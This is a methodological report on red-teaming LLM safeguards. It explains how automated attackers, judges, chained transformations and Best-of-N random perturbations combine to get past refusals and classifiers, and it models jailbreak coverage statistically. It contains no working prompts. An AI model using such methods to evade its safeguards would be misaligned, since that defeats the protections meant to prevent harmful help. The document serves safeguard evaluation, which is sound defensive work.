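# How cheap components combine into strong attacks on AI safeguards, and what that means for safeguard testing

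## Safeguards, automated attackers and the way they are tested

Large language models are programs that answer written requests with text, computer code or actions on a computer. The most capable of them could help a user break into protected software or work with dangerous microbes, so the companies that offer them to the public add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where its safeguards fail. Much of this work is now automated, with one language model writing the attacks and another grading the results.

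Red teamers usually report a success rate for each attacker or technique separately. But real attackers can combine several tools that seldom work alone, feeding the results of one into the next. How much testers can learn about such attackers from separate tests depends on how the safeguards work and what the testers count.

### Layers of protection

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists three layers of protection for the model: refusals trained into it, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fuller account. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and protections.

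Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model's initial training on text, the developer trains it on harmful requests and rewards answers that decline or stay within safe limits. For Astra, OpenAI added adversarial training, which uses requests disguised the way an attacker would disguise them. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

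Classifiers are separate programs that label the model's inputs and outputs. Astra has two tiers of them. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if so. Some of the fast classifiers use Astra's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer partway through while a further check runs.

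Account monitoring tracks users over time. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and can then restrict or ban it. An attacker can therefore lose the account, not just the single attempt that a refusal blocks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar mix. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A user who triggers the safeguards may still get an answer. When the earlier Fable 5 launched, queries on some topics went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and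 some of those sessions were harmless. A developer can nearly always catch more attacks by blocking more harmless requests.

In this report, "target" means the model under attack plus any safeguards around it during the test. Two figures for the same model may therefore be for different targets. For example, OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations on Astra without the classifiers that protect it in production, so they measured only refusal training. OpenAI's outside red teamers attacked a version with the other safeguards in place.

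### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks are far more useful to an attacker than others. One may produce a single mildly improper answer and never work again. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, without being redesigned for each request.

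Universality matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons assumes that a novice would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so the company worries more about a method that keeps working than about a single answer that gets past one layer. Testers choose their own threshold for how many requests a method must succeed on to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets it at 75% of the requests in a domain, or at least 54 of 72.

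Anthropic treats breadth as a matter of degree in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026 as a common vocabulary for developers and governments. The scale adds up scores for breadth, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn it into a running attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but never lower. One listed reason to raise it is that the jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses to create a materially worse risk.

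### The automated attacker

An automated attack needs at least a source of attempts and a way to tell whether they worked. Commonly, an attacker model, which is a language model set to write or revise attacks, receives a harmful request and disguises it. The program sends the disguised version to the target, and each such attempt is called a query. A judge then scores the target's answer. The judge, which some papers call a discriminator or an oracle, may be another language model or a fixed rule.

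The process can stop there, or the score can go back to the attacker model and shape the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most successful attacks that use this feedback as one loop: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones and update the method. Gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red teaming all fit this outline, but they differ in how they propose candidates and update the method.

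Timm and colleagues distinguish between static and dynamic attacks. A static attack is fixed before the target has answered anything, even if a language model wrote it. A dynamic attack queries the target repeatedly and changes according to the replies. An adaptive attack is built or tuned against a particular defence. It often involves a dynamic search, but it can also come from a person studying how a filter works and planning around it.

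An attacker's access to the model limits which of these methods they can use. With white-box access, in the terms Nasr and colleagues use, an attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which sometimes include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word. In the most restricted form, the attacker sees only the finished text, much like an ordinary customer of a commercial service.

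Testers often get something in between. OpenAI told its outside red teamers which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and its own staff could also see Astra's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Testers with that much information ought to find weaknesses sooner than a customer would.

Judging needs care because an answer can sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Timm and colleagues have a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, give each answer three scores between 0 and 1: how fully it complies, how well it addresses the original request, and what fraction of the harmful content on a prepared checklist it contains. An attempt counts as a success only if compliance and relevance both reach 0.75 and the checklist score reaches 0.5. Other teams have several judge models vote. Either way, errors in judging directly affect the reported success rate.

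### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests that succeed. The two shares can lie far apart. Suppose a tester has $R$ harmful requests and makes $n$ attempts at each, and let $s_{rj}$ equal 1 if attempt $j$ at request $r$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{rate per attempt}=\frac{1}{Rn}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{rj},\qquad \text{rate per request}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_{j}\,s_{rj}.$$

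The same success rate per attempt can correspond to different success rates per request. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per request is also 3% if all the successes fall on the same three requests, but it is 30% if they fall on 30 different requests. An attacker who needs only one good answer to each request gets ten times as many requests answered in the second case.

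OpenAI uses both ways of counting for Astra, but counts the defender's successes, so higher figures are better for the defender. For a fixed set of attack prompts, it reports the share that the model refused. For attackers that hold a conversation and adapt as they go, it reports a worst-case figure for a budget of $n$ attempts, counting a success for the model only if all $n$ fail.

### One attacker at a time

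In the usual test, researchers collect a list of harmful requests, pick several attack techniques or attacker models, run each separately against the target, and report a success rate for each. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is a large example. It tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and confirmed a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), covered two of those models and used three judges. Both models resisted most attacks. Static obfuscation (fixed ways of disguising the text of a request) hardly worked, and adaptive iterative attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

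That is worth knowing, and separate runs are the natural way to learn it. They show a developer which kind of attack to work on next, and they let anyone compare two models on equal terms. OpenAI's fixed prompt set for Astra does the second job well. The figures are the share of attack prompts that each model refused, without production classifiers:

| Category of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
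|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is very large, but the comparison favours the newer model. Attacker models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the older model, Sol, was bound to do badly, and nobody had searched for prompts that exploit Astra's specific vulnerabilities. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that had played no role in producing Astra's training data. OpenAI's conversational attackers also help, because they respond to Astra's answers.

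Nasr and colleagues raise a similar objection to the general practice. They argue that most published defences have been tested against either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic search algorithm with little computing power. The team tuned attacks to each of 12 such defences and raised the attacker's success rate above 90% for most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. Even this much harsher test used the attack that the team thought most likely to beat each defence, so the results are informative about strong single attackers but much less so about several weak ones working together.

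### Who relies on the results

Developers use red-teaming results to decide whether to release a model. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Releasing it was defensible only if its safeguards would hold. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company put mitigations in place. One measured part of the internal testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under test. These results went into an internal report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on that report, and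 the company's leadership used it to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

The difference between the two findings shows how much a clean result depends on who does the testing. If OpenAI had relied only on the four firms, it would have released Astra with weaknesses that its own staff found with more access and a great deal of computing power.

Outside evaluators use such tests to rank companies, as FAR.AI does on its public leaderboard. Governments have begun to act on them too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce responded to a reported jailbreak by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, although it described the problem as potentially a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.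 Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often, according to The Decoder.

A safeguard that scores 99% against one known technique has done about as well as it can on the usual kind of test, but the score doesn't show what happens when someone combines that technique with others. The people who build and test safeguards know this. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes "activity that becomes harmful in combination", and Timm and colleagues tell developers to test compositions of attacks as well as individual prompts. Most published tables still have one row per attacker, which leaves open whether someone could succeed by combining attackers that each fail alone.

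## When a combination counts as stronger than its parts

A composed adversary is an attacker made of several components that pass results to one another. A component may be a generator that writes attempts, a transformation that alters them, a search rule for choosing the next attempt, or a judge. To check a claim that weak components make a strong attacker, a tester has to know in what sense the components are weak and how much each would have achieved alone.

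### Three meanings of "weak"

A weak generator is a source of attack attempts that rarely or never succeeds on its own. How weak it looks depends on the target and the method of counting. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked several small open models behind a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. Against one of them, Gemma-2-9B, a fixed transformation succeeded in only 0.22% of attempts. Yet over 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, the model gave the harmful help at least once for 15 of the requests.

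A generator can also be weak in the sense of being a small model with low general capability, and such a model can still attack successfully. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated attack methods with the same attacker model, which has only 7 billion parameters. Each method could make up to 100 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. Averaged over five targets, the least successful method succeeded on 28% of the requests and the most successful on 99%. A safety classifier judged the results, which can inflate success rates, but the gap between the methods is far too wide for that to explain, so the small model's success depended on the method it was used in.

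A third kind of weakness is a narrow range of attempts. A set of eight fixed templates allows only eight different attempts at each request, however large the budget. He and colleagues tested two such sets, and one broke 91% of requests on average while the other broke 24%, so a narrow range doesn't imply a low success rate. A generator that produces thousands of different texts can also be narrow, though less visibly, if those texts all break the same three requests.

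Repetition can make up for a low success rate, but once a generator has run out of new attempts, only a different component can help.

### Four ways to combine components

The simplest combination is to repeat and select. A generator makes many attempts at a request $x$, and a judge picks out any that succeed. Failures have no effect on later attempts, so the attacker could send all the attempts at once.

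In a search with feedback, such as the loop Nasr and colleagues describe, earlier replies and scores shape the next attempt. Mutation, a small random or model-written change to an earlier attempt, usually works this way, with the judge selecting which attempts to change further.

An attacker can also chain transformations by applying a second one to the output of the first, so that the target receives $M_2(M_1(x))$. The order matters because the second transformation may erase the first. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple transformations and used classifiers to check whether both changes were still present in the final text, since a pair that leaves only one is effectively a single transformation.

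Finally, an attacker can divide a harmful task among several models. Testers then have to count the attack as successful only if the whole task gets done, since most of the pieces may be harmless.

Many attacks combine these methods. One attack from He and colleagues has a small model rewrite the request, applies two simple transformations to the result, and repeats the process up to 20 times. The attack's overall success rate can't show which step mattered, so the team also tested versions with one step removed.

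### What a combination has to beat

Suppose component A breaks 4 of 100 requests with ten attempts at each, component B breaks 3 others with ten attempts at each, and neither would break more with extra attempts. A combination of A and B gets 20 attempts at each request, the same number as the two components had in total.

If the combination breaks 6 requests, it beats A, its better component, but does worse than running both separately, which breaks 7. If it breaks 20, it breaks 13 more than the separate runs, and that difference is the interaction gain.

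The general definition needs some notation. Let $U_i(b)$ be the set of requests that component $i$ breaks within $b$ attempts per request, and let $U_C(B)$ be the set that the combination breaks with a budget of $B$. With $R$ requests and $k$ components,

$$\text{interaction gain}=\frac{1}{R}\left(|U_C(B)|-\max_{b_1+\dots+b_k=B}\big|U_1(b_1)\cup\dots\cup U_k(b_k)\big|\right).$$

The maximum is over all ways of splitting the budget, including giving all of it to the best component. A combination with a positive interaction gain must therefore also beat that component running alone on the full budget. The gain can be negative, which means the components interfere with each other.

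Researchers often use an easier comparison, or sometimes a harder one. The table lists four comparisons, from easiest to hardest, with the number of requests the combination would have to exceed in each. The numbers are based on A breaking 2 requests on its first attempt at each. In the last column, the three requests that B breaks are all among the four that A breaks.

| Comparison | A and B break different requests | B breaks only requests that A breaks |
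|---|---|---|
| Best component, used once | 2 | 2 |
| Best component, same budget | 4 | 4 |
| All components, run separately | 7 | 4 |
| Sum of their separate successes | 7 | 7 |

A combination that breaks 6 requests has no interaction gain in the first case but a gain of 2 requests in the second. Comparing the combination with the sum of successes hides that gain, because the sum counts the shared requests twice. The sum is still useful when a published table gives success rates but doesn't say which requests each attack broke. Running the components separately can never break more requests than the sum, so a combination that beats the sum must have an interaction gain, while one that doesn't may or may not have one.

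Cancer researchers have also had to distinguish drugs that strengthen each other from drugs that act separately. In a melanoma trial, 24% of patients responded to one drug and 54% to another. The median time before the disease progressed was about 3 months on the first drug, 7 on the second, and more than 12 on both together. The drugs could produce this result without helping each other. *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability* (Palmer and Sorger, 2017) simulated patients who each got only the benefit of whichever drug suited them better, and predicted a median of about 14 months. The predicted benefit shrinks as the two groups of responders overlap more, and disappears if the responses match completely. Separate action explained most of the successful combinations the paper examined. One exception was a pair of drugs that held back human melanomas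 in mice for five times as long as separate action predicted.

A combined attack can outperform each of its techniques even if none of them makes another more effective. If different requests are vulnerable to different techniques, a program that tries several will succeed on more requests than any one technique would.

Small differences in these counts may also be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues changed the random seed in one of their tests, the number of requests broken fell from 15 to 8 out of 100. A result of 6 against 7 would therefore be almost no evidence of which attack is stronger.

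### Matching the budgets

The last three of the four comparisons depend on a matched budget, meaning the combination and its alternatives get the same resources. He and colleagues measure this budget in calls to the target. Every reply uses one call, including refusals and replies from a warm-up phase. They chose this measure because every attack has to query the target, outsiders can count the queries, and repeated harmful requests can get an account banned.

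The best attack to compare against can depend on the call budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, a search guided by an attacker model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while random changes to the text succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and the guided search on 91.5%. A combination tested at 100 calls therefore has to beat the component that does best at 100, even if another component does better at five.

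Counting only target calls leaves out the attacker's own computing, so He and colleagues report calls to the attacker model separately. They found that no method using an attacker model was best on both measures throughout. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead converts all the work of target, attacker and judge into arithmetic operations. Running a model once takes roughly $2NL$ operations, where $N$ is its number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. This measure suits the question of whether many components that each need little computation can replace one that needs a lot. However, it is hard to apply to commercial models whose size is secret, and a single total does not reflect that an attacker may have plenty of computing power but only one account.

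*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark of reimplemented attacks, keeps each attack's original settings and plots its success against the tokens it used. This is sensible for checking published results, but it can't show whether a combination succeeded more often because of its design or because it used more tokens.

Some published claims about combinations compare attacks with unequal budgets. Zhang and colleagues report that one combination, a transformation repeated 100 times, broke 9 to 68 times as many requests as the sum of its parts. But that sum counts only one attempt with the transformation. Repetition isn't an attack on its own, so a fairer test compares the combination with 100 attempts at the plain request. When the team ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 attempts per request broke 7 of 100 requests without the transformation and 67 with it. The combination does have an advantage,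 but the multiples of 9 to 68 exaggerate it.

An earlier version of their experiment sent the same text 100 times to a target whose randomness was switched off, so the 100 recorded attempts were in effect one. The team noticed, turned the randomness on and ran everything again.

Bugnot and colleagues gave each pair of transformations one attempt per request and tested whether it beat both of its members, which also got one attempt each. Most pairs failed even this easy test. A pair that passed might still do worse than an attacker who used two attempts to try each member in turn. The final score may also overstate the pairs' performance, because it includes a pair only on requests where both transformations survived, but includes its members on all 520 requests.

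### Why boosting gives no guarantee here

Boosting, a well-known machine learning method, provably combines many poor prediction rules into an accurate one. Each rule labels examples "yes" or "no". A weak learner is an algorithm whose rules are wrong slightly less often than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, makes the condition exact. A class of concepts is weakly learnable if there are an algorithm and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every concept $c$ in the class, every probability distribution $D$ over the examples and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ a rule $h$ for which

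$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[h(x)\neq c(x)\right]\le\frac12-\frac{1}{p(n,s)}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the examples, $s$ is the size of the concept, and the running time must be polynomial in $n$, $s$ and $1/\delta$. Schapire proved that every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable, meaning an efficient algorithm can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof trains the weak learner three times, and each run produces a rule. The second run uses a mixture of examples on which the first rule is right only about half the time, so the learner has to find something new. The third run uses examples on which the first two rules disagree. If each rule has an error of at most $a$ on the examples it was trained for, a majority vote of the three has an error of at most $3a^2-2a^3$. An error of 40% falls to about 35%. Repeating the whole procedure with the improved rules lowers it to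 about 28%, and further repetitions bring it towards zero.

This only works because the learner must beat chance under every distribution. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, gives an example of what happens otherwise. Suppose 1% of the examples are trivial to label and labelling the rest is as hard as a standard problem in cryptography. A learner that labels the trivial ones correctly and guesses at random on the others does better than chance overall. But no combination of such rules can do much better than a single one, because they contain no information about the hard examples.

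A learner needs a vote because it doesn't know which of its rules is right about a new example, but an attacker with a reliable judge can check each attempt and needs only one success, so the 50% threshold no longer matters. Kearns proved a result that fits this situation better. It covers learners that never make one kind of mistake and avoid at least a small share of the other kind, with each new run trained only on what the earlier runs missed. Similarly, if every round of an attack breaks at least a share $\gamma$ of the requests that are still unbroken, the share left after $\ell$ rounds is at most $(1-\gamma)^\ell$. With $\gamma$ at 5%, 90 rounds would be enough to break all of 100 requests.

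But that assumption has to hold for whatever requests remain, even when only one is left. So it requires that at least one component can break each request, which is what a good safeguard is meant to prevent. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes boosting as a game in which an opponent chooses the examples and the learner has to beat chance whatever the choice. A defender playing against an attacker would choose the requests that no component can break.

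Suppose component $i$ has a chance $q_i(r)$ of breaking request $r$ on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. Running all the components separately, with $b_i$ attempts for each, breaks the request with probability

$$1-\prod_i\left(1-q_i(r)\right)^{b_i}.$$

If every $q_i(r)$ is zero, the result is zero for any budget, and such a request can succeed only through interaction between components. For example, a target might have an input filter and a model trained to refuse. One transformation gets requests past the filter, but the model still refuses them. Another would get the model to comply, but the filter always catches it. Each transformation has a success rate of zero on its own. Chaining them could get a request through both layers if neither change undid the other, but it could also fail completely, and a tester can't predict which will happen from the individual success rates.

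A tester can't confirm that a component's success rate is exactly zero. A component that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Over 1,000 independent attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once on its own.

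## What repeated attempts achieve

When a generator simply repeats random attempts until a judge finds a success, whatever the combination gains over a single attempt comes from repetition.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If independent attempts at a request each have the same chance $p$ of success, $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

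$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, this chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

Averaging it over all the requests in a test gives the expected coverage, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once within a given query budget. Zhang and colleagues take the term from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of repeated attempts at ordinary problems such as coding. One model in that study fixed 15.9% of the software faults in a benchmark with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. At the time, the best system limited to a single attempt fixed 43%.

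The average success rate per attempt says little about coverage at larger budgets. In each row of this table, 1% of attempts succeed on average:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one request in 100, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

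A tester who tries each request once can't tell these targets apart, but an attacker with 100 attempts per request gets most requests answered by the first target and almost none by the third. For a given average success rate per attempt $\bar p$, expected coverage after $k$ attempts can't exceed $1-(1-\bar p)^k$, and it reaches that limit only if every request is equally vulnerable. Uneven vulnerability lowers coverage because a higher success rate adds less on a request that would probably be answered within $k$ attempts anyway.

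Success rates against real targets can fall far below the limit. In one round of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma-2-9B 100 times per request behind each of two defences. One defence, in which the model assesses each request itself, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. The classifier let through about 20 times as many attempts, but the attack succeeded on only 10 of 100 requests against it, compared with 12 against the self-assessment. At those average rates, the limits are about 99 requests for the classifier and 18 for the self-assessment. The successes against the classifier must have been concentrated on a few requests. The classifier always gives the same result for the same text, and this attack sent the same text every time, so most requests had either a good chance of succeeding or none.

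Tests of agent hijacking show similar unevenness. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for another person. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), describes attacks on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must have been nearly immune.

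### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how well repeated attempts worked against the commercial models of its time. The generator made small random changes to the characters of a harmful request but kept it readable. It used no language model and no information about the target. For each of 159 requests, the team sent up to 10,000 variations, and GPT-4o graded the answers until it found a harmful one. People then reviewed every answer GPT-4o had flagged.

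When the team sent each request once in its plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one of the 159 requests (0.6%). With 100 random variations of each request, it gave harmful help at least once on 41% of them, and with 10,000 variations, on 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 variations. The attack succeeded on about half of the requests or more on all eight models.

Those models are long out of date, and the test conditions favoured the attacker. The team switched off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same.

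Resending a request unchanged also breaks some targets, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. But over 500 attempts, the random changes broke between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending did, on the strongest model from each of three companies. The attack also kept working when the team set the models to choose the most likely word each time, though coverage fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

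A variation that had worked once was not a reliable jailbreak. When the team sent each successful variation another 100 times, the average success rate was between 15% and 46%, depending on the model. That is much higher than a fresh random variation could achieve on most requests, so selecting the variations the judge marked as successful had found more effective texts as well as lucky answers.

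Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took, the rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests are harder to get answered than others, and this spread in difficulty determines how coverage grows with more attempts.

### Why the curve flattens

If every request were equally vulnerable, the unbroken share would fall exponentially. With $p$ at 1%, each further 100 attempts would break 63% of the requests that remained. Hughes and colleagues observed much slower progress. Their coverage $C(k)$ roughly followed a power law,

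$$-\log C(k)\approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. When coverage is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the unbroken share. With $b$ at 0.3, ten times as many attempts therefore only halve that share.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the two patterns. It reports fitted values of $b$ between 0.26 and 0.49 for six commercial models, and confirms that each individual request still follows the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average, because success rates differ so much between requests.

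The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes this easy to derive. Suppose the success rates of the requests have the density

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that set its shape and $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The expected unbroken share after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^k$ only raises the exponent of $1-p$, so the integral is another Beta constant:

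$$1-C(k)=\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large $k$, the last fraction approaches $k^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$1-C(k)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

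This is a power law with $b=\alpha$. For example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 29.7 gives an average success rate of 1%, as in the earlier table. Coverage is then 36% after 100 attempts, 66% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000.

Making $k$ attempts at each request breaks most of those whose success rate per attempt is well above $1/k$. The requests still unbroken mostly have lower rates, and the share of requests with a rate below $1/k$ shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. Later attempts therefore go to harder and harder requests.

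Other distributions can also produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears whenever the density near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. The easy requests hardly matter at large budgets. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law in the Best-of-N data, and its coverage rose faster. The attack broke every request within the budget, so the list contained no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise.

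### Estimating coverage from stored attempts

Suppose $s$ of a tester's $M$ stored attempts at a request succeeded, and the tester wants to estimate the chance of at least one success in a smaller number of attempts, $N$. Substituting $s/M$ for the true per-attempt success rate $p$ gives $1-(1-s/M)^N$, which is too low on average because overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

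The exact estimator avoids this bias:

$$1-\binom{M-s}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $N$ stored attempts that contain only failures. If there are fewer than $N$ failures, no such selection exists and the estimate is 1. Coverage is the average of this estimate over the requests. With one success in 100 attempts, the exact estimate for a budget of 50 attempts is 50%, whereas substituting the observed rate into $1-(1-0.01)^{50}$ gives 39.5%.

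The tester must fix $M$ in advance. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, which saves queries but makes the success rate harder to estimate. For a request with a true success rate of 1%, estimating the rate as one divided by the number of attempts would then give about 4.7% on average. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this stopping rule explains why two ways of estimating $b$ agreed less well on the jailbreak data than on mathematics problems, which each received 10,000 attempts.

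### Forecasting larger budgets

The exact estimator only works up to the $M$ attempts the tester has made. To predict coverage with more attempts, researchers have to assume something about the requests that haven't succeeded yet.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict coverage at 10,000. The average error on text requests was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

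Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made forecasts from 100 attempts per request. They assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution and find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the observed numbers of successes. Then they start from the measured coverage at $n$ attempts and extend it along the power law:

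$$C(N)\approx 1-\bigl(1-C(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the fitted value. Across twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the basic formula missed by 12.04 points, because that method assumes a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

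These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, with a classifier as the judge:

| Attack | Measured coverage at 1,000 attempts | Forecast from observed rates | Forecast from the Beta fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write suffixes | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random character changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Model trained to rewrite requests | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The suffix-writing model was more successful than random character changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. A test with one attempt per request would have misidentified the stronger attack for any attacker able to make a moderate number of attempts.

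Feng and colleagues can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of coverage. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted that an attacker making random character changes would need 466 attempts to reach 95% coverage on Llama-3.1-8B. The measured number was 484.

A Beta distribution can't include a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That would be badly wrong for a target like the one in the second row of the first table, where half of the requests never get an answer.

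*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. On small open models, the exponent kept rising as attempts increased, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli's statistical model assumes that the logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution would. Fitted to 100 random variations per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two AI models. The Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

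That comparison supports Biroli's account of the curve, but the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict the outcome of only 10,000. Most of the experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access, though the same statistical model also fitted a smaller test with character changes.

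Biroli also attributes the sudden steepening of some measured curves at large budgets to the finite list of requests in a test. Once the attack has broken nearly all of them, the curve depends only on the hardest one left, and the chance that a single request survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Other researchers had read the steepening as a change in the underlying law. On one model with 3 billion parameters, it began after only about 100 attempts at each of 400 requests. The steep end of such a curve is therefore no evidence that harder requests outside the list would also break quickly.

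### When the formula fails

All these calculations require the attempts to differ from one another. In the early experiment, Zhang and colleagues had in effect repeated one attempt a hundred times. The mistake was hard to spot because every stored answer had come from the model, and the answers differed slightly because of how the server grouped its computations.

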